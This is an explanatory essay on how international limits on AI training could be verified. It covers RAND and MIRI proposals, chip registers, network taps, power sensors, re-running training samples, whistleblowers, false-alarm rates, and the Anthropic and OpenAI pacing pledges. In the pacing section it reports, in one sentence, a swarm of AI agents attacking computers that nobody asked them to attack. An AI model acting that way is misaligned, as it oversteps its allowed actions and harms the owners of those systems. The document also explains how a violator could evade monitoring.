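The laws and export controls on AI described so far bind companies, and a government can enforce them with subpoenas and fines. A treaty that limited AI training would bind governments too. The United States and China would each want assurance that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model, but neither could search the other's laboratories without permission. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had this problem for half a century. AI is easier to police in one respect, because training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological weapons plant might fit in one room.

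### What an agreement would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, start from declarations. Each government would report its large clusters (groups of AI chips under one owner) and what they had been doing. The other side would then have to establish four things:

- the chips really did the declared work;
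- the declared work obeyed the rule;
- the declared clusters did no other large job;
- no large cluster is missing from the list.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks and would choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster (both figures are invented). A sensible violator would build a hidden cluster, so the system would catch about 30 percent of violators, however good the inspections at declared sites were.

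By "large" Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The most detailed draft treaty sets its limits much lower.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. It proposes to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while leaving existing models in use.

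A proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The European Union's threshold for paperwork is ten times higher than the ban. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the proposed limit, though it falls below every compute threshold in current laws. The drafters chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

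Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example of training compute, 16 of them would take three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly six years to reach the banned level. Reaching the banned level in 90 days would take about 370 chips. To train that quickly, a violator would have to link about 23 unmonitored groups of 16 or hide a larger group.

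Because developers can also improve models by finding better algorithms, the treaty would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce these restrictions.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powers could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The council would therefore press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary, and the coalition would disrupt forbidden projects outside it. The drafters accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and could expose secrets, and that governments do not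 yet have the political will to sign it.

### Pacing without a treaty

The leading American companies have proposed something much looser. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers in July that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

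The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and after that governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

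Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added an outline for American legislation in November. It includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI proposed agreed ceilings on capability the same day, and its proposal would also let companies continue once they had shown adequate safeguards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a particular jurisdiction, and suggests that national rules may be a good place to start.

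Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as saying that no security or safety incident prompted the decision. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

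The delay puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't confirm the delay from public information. They would have to know what Anthropic's chips were doing in December, and a company that is short of chips or behind schedule looks the same to them as one that is holding back. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started work and could in principle check.

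A rival government would get even less from such a promise. A laboratory's report, as summarised by Fudan University, supports a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together under effective verification. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But like the yearly declarations under the bioweapons treaty, it would carry only what each government chooses to report.

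### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on the chips' own records, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer would try to answer all four questions by itself, so a cheater would have to fool several at once. They treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements.

| Method | What it could detect | Readiness |
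|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Usable now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Satellite and power-grid data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now |
| Records signed by the chips | False reports and undeclared work | Limited versions exist, probably too insecure to use against a state |
| Network taps | False reports and undeclared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
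| Power sensors and re-running samples | False reports and undeclared work | Needs new devices and jointly guarded computers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Any violation, with luck | In use now for other weapons |

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

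Each country would list its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit the sites, check a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras. They wouldn't have to count every chip, because if an operator had removed 5 percent of the chips at a site, checking 60 random positions would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The main difficulty is that companies sold millions of chips before anyone kept a register of them. The 50,000 chips in dispute in the Megaspeed case could simultaneously carry out more than 130 training runs that MIRI's limits would forbid.

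Satellites and power-grid records can help find the biggest sites. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts. The 370 chips in the example above would draw only half a megawatt. Baker and colleagues add that a government could put a data centre underground or under water, although the unusual construction would involve more people who might reveal it. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that could withstand a hostile state is at least two years away.

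### Checking what the chips do

The fullest evidence would come from the chips. A chip with a feature called secure boot runs only approved system software. That software could sign a record of which program and data produced which model, and an inspector could check the signature. Developers have already released a limited, open-source version of such records.

Verification is difficult because the government under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and may have influence over their manufacturer. Hardware security also has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in similar technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, based on figures from Baker and colleagues.

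Chips could be built to stop working unless inspectors periodically renewed a licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Network taps, which are separate from the chips, could copy a random sample of the data passing between them. Software would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work ought to produce. Both governments could examine the taps, and technicians could fit some versions to existing machines. However, the fastest connections are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so a simple tap would miss much of the traffic. Encryption would hide the rest unless the operator shared the key.

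Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor placed beside each AI chip inside a casing that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Developing the device might take one to two years, and mass-producing and installing it another year. Funders have put little money into this work so far. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, which would buy perhaps a few dozen AI servers.

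Inspectors could check a training run by repeating samples of it. The developer would save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, load the saved copy on computers that both sides trusted, repeat that part of the training, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two would match only approximately, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

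If a developer had invented 5 percent of its training record, 60 random samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including an invented part. If it had invented half a percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Researchers have shown that a developer might fabricate a record that passes this test without doing the training, and inspectors would need further tests to detect that.

Re-running declared work also can't show what else the chips did. To check that, inspectors would fit power sensors, estimate the site's total computing, and subtract the declared work. If almost nothing remained, the site would have had too little computing left for a forbidden run.

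Even a small measurement error could hide a banned training run. The 20,000-chip developer in the earlier example does about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the sensors were accurate to within 5 percent (an assumed figure), the uncertainty would be 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the size of a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 percent would hide the same amount. Baker and colleagues say the method suits agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use, but MIRI's agreement can tolerate little.

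Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips, instead of recording the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but slowly with the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, since writing 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each would send out only 400 kilobytes a second. But to train a model with 100 billion weights together, many groups would have to exchange updates of perhaps 200 gigabytes. At 400 kilobytes a second, one exchange would take almost six days, and training normally needs thousands of them.

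Limiting communication between groups of chips is one of the more promising ideas because inspectors would never see any code. But researchers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges between groups. The limit also does nothing about training inside a single group, and 128 H100s alone would reach the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban in about eight and a half months.

### Asking the people who work there

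Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation or reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest two methods that need no new technology. Employees could be shown part of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government can't easily silence one worried engineer.

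Insiders may take years to expose a violation of a limit on AI training. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West waited more than 15 years for the first important defector. A state can choose loyal staff, watch them and punish their families. AI projects may also need fewer people as AI does more of the research, though somebody will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

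Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other country's cooperation, and an informer inside a project can reveal things that no sensor would detect. But smaller countries would have to trust the agencies of larger ones. An accuser may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source, which was a problem for the Biological Weapons Convention too.

### How many alarms would be false

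In the earlier example of 10,000 biological plants, false alarms would far outnumber true ones. There are far fewer large AI sites. Suppose there are 200, two of which are breaking the rule, and inspectors flag 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of innocent sites. They would flag about 12 sites, about 10 of them innocent.

| | Biological plants | AI sites, one method | AI sites, two independent methods |
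|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Violators | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| True alarms | 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| False alarms | about 500 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 0.6% | 15% | 77% |

With one method, inspectors would raise about two true alarms and ten false ones. Investigating twelve sites is manageable, but investigating 500 plants is not. The last column assumes that inspectors treat a site as suspicious only if two methods flag it, and that the methods make unrelated mistakes. Unrelated mistakes are more plausible for AI than for vaccine plants, because a power meter and a whistleblower go wrong for different reasons. Requiring two methods to agree lowers the chance of flagging a given violator from 90 to 81 percent.

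All four inputs for AI are guesses. The number of violators can't be known in advance, and nobody can measure the detection and false-alarm rates until a trial includes someone who is really trying to cheat. The number of sites depends on the treaty's threshold. If a low threshold brought in 2,000 sites and there were still two violators, one method would produce about 100 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm was correct would fall below 2 percent. The table also omits hidden clusters, which a careful violator would use.

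An AI operator suspected of breaking the limit would have better ways to show that it had complied than the owner of a vaccine plant. It could open more records, repeat more of its work in front of inspectors or, as Baker and colleagues suggest, shut the suspect cluster down for a while. Refusing to do so would therefore be some evidence of a violation, whereas a drug company's refusal often isn't, because it has ordinary trade secrets to protect.

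### When large sites stop mattering

AI training is easier to verify than biological work only as long as training dangerous models requires many chips in one place, and three developments could remove that requirement.

The first is better algorithms. If they improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier for compute thresholds, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would in two years match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The council could lower the limit, but each cut would cover smaller sites and bring more inspections and false alarms. Baker and colleagues think no agreement could hold back a given capability forever, but that verification can allow oversight of the most advanced models for a time, while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later take little compute to develop.

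Second, a violator could spread training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods of distributed training will let several sites of about 5,000 chips each train a model together, and that a government breaking a treaty would probably train this way. Inspectors might then have to monitor quite small data centres. If thousands of ordinary home computers could do the job, monitoring AI chips would not detect it, and inspectors would depend on the many people involved for information.

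Research is the hardest activity to police. A few people might find a better training method by running small experiments on 16 chips, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors would have to decide whether an algorithm made AI cheaper to run for a hospital or brought superintelligence closer, and many algorithms would do both. Members of the bioweapons treaty face a similar question about defensive research with dangerous microbes. To police research, the draft depends on interviews and whistleblowers, without chip counts to corroborate them.

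### What inspectors would see

American officials opposed the bioweapons protocol partly because inspectors might learn company secrets. AI companies have more to lose from a single leak, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of who owns which chips, which are only moderately sensitive, from records of what the chips did, which would include weights, code and training data, a developer's most valuable assets.

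Inspectors may be able to test a model without seeing it. Confidential computing lets two parties put encrypted data into a chip that will decrypt it only for a program both have approved. The program might test whether a model can help design a pathogen. The chip then signs the result, without revealing the model to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of test in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot doesn't show that the chips would resist a government determined to steal the model or fake the result.

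The other method needs less trust in the chips. The two governments would set up a small "trusted cluster" to re-run declared work. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the country under inspection would guard the room around them and control everything that left it. The only output might be "complied" or "did not comply". Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order", because each side must be sure that the other has hidden nothing in the equipment.

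Limiting how much information inspectors can take out of the room protects model weights very well. At 1,000 bytes a day, taking out a one-terabyte model would require almost three million years. The limit protects ideas much less well, because a description of a training method might fit in a few thousand bytes, or in an inspector's memory. Baker and colleagues mention inspectors who volunteer to work in isolation, and AI inspectors whose memories the host could erase afterwards, though both sides would still need to trust that AI.

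### Would the developers' support survive inspections?

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a working trial of verification in 2026. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators with access like an employee's could learn a great deal, including how the company trains its models and whether it carried out a promised delay.

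But Anthropic invited these evaluators, and can presumably end the arrangement. An international treaty would bring in inspectors acting for China, or for an agency in which China had a say. Amodei wants to keep American export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, so his stated support for evaluators is weak evidence of how he would receive Chinese inspectors. Drug companies kept opposing visits even after trial inspections had protected their secrets and the draft protocol had banned sampling. Nvidia already objects to chips that report their location, a much smaller imposition than inspections.

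Developers might still accept inspections if the alternative were worse for them. A company that fears being overtaken by a less careful rival gains from a rule that binds both. Baker and colleagues also suggest that if exporters could verify how customers use chips, governments might replace some of today's blanket export bans, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to cooperate. Commercial interest is probably a better basis for support than a company's declared concern about safety, because it would outlast public attention.

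### The sceptics' case

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an instrument that can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

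The objection is strong against any rule about what a model can do or how safely it behaves. It is weaker against a limit on training compute, because chips and electricity are physical and inspectors can measure both. But as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a government could obey a compute limit exactly and still build something dangerous.

Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest it may be too early for formal arms control, and discuss starting with confidence-building measures like the bioweapons treaty's yearly declarations, which have done little to build confidence. Good verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

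Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They argue that inspectors who can enter buildings can make up for technology that doesn't exist yet, so governments could verify many agreements soon if they had to. They assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the practical objections would matter less in that case, but governments with weaker political will would probably refuse the access that the early methods depend on.

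### Ratings for verified limits and for pledges

In the ratings below, MIRI's draft is the example of a verified limit, and the pledges are Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed ceilings. Another government cannot enforce either pledge.

| Failure mode | Verified limit on training | Unverified pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | Partly repeats | Partly repeats |
| Verification gap | Partly repeats | Repeats |
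| Industry opposition | Too early to rate | Partly repeats |
| Coverage gap | Partly repeats | Repeats |

A limit on the number of training operations is clear, and MIRI's council could change it without unanimous agreement. But the limit would stop much harmless training, and the ban on research would be as hard to interpret as the Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose. Anthropic's promise is specific about timing, while OpenAI hasn't yet said what number it would stay under.

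Governments could detect a large violation at a declared site with methods that exist or are a few years away, although no one has tested them on a state that was cheating. A small or scattered violation would be much harder to find. The evaluators at Anthropic are an improvement in verifying pledges, but they cover only one company and report on a promise that the company wrote.

No government has tried to impose a verified limit, so the strength of its opponents is untested. Companies don't need to lobby for easier terms in pledges because they set the terms themselves, though Anthropic does lose something by its delay.

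A treaty that included the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and control over chip supplies would slow the others. A pledge binds only the company that makes it, and a competitor can use the six weeks to catch up.
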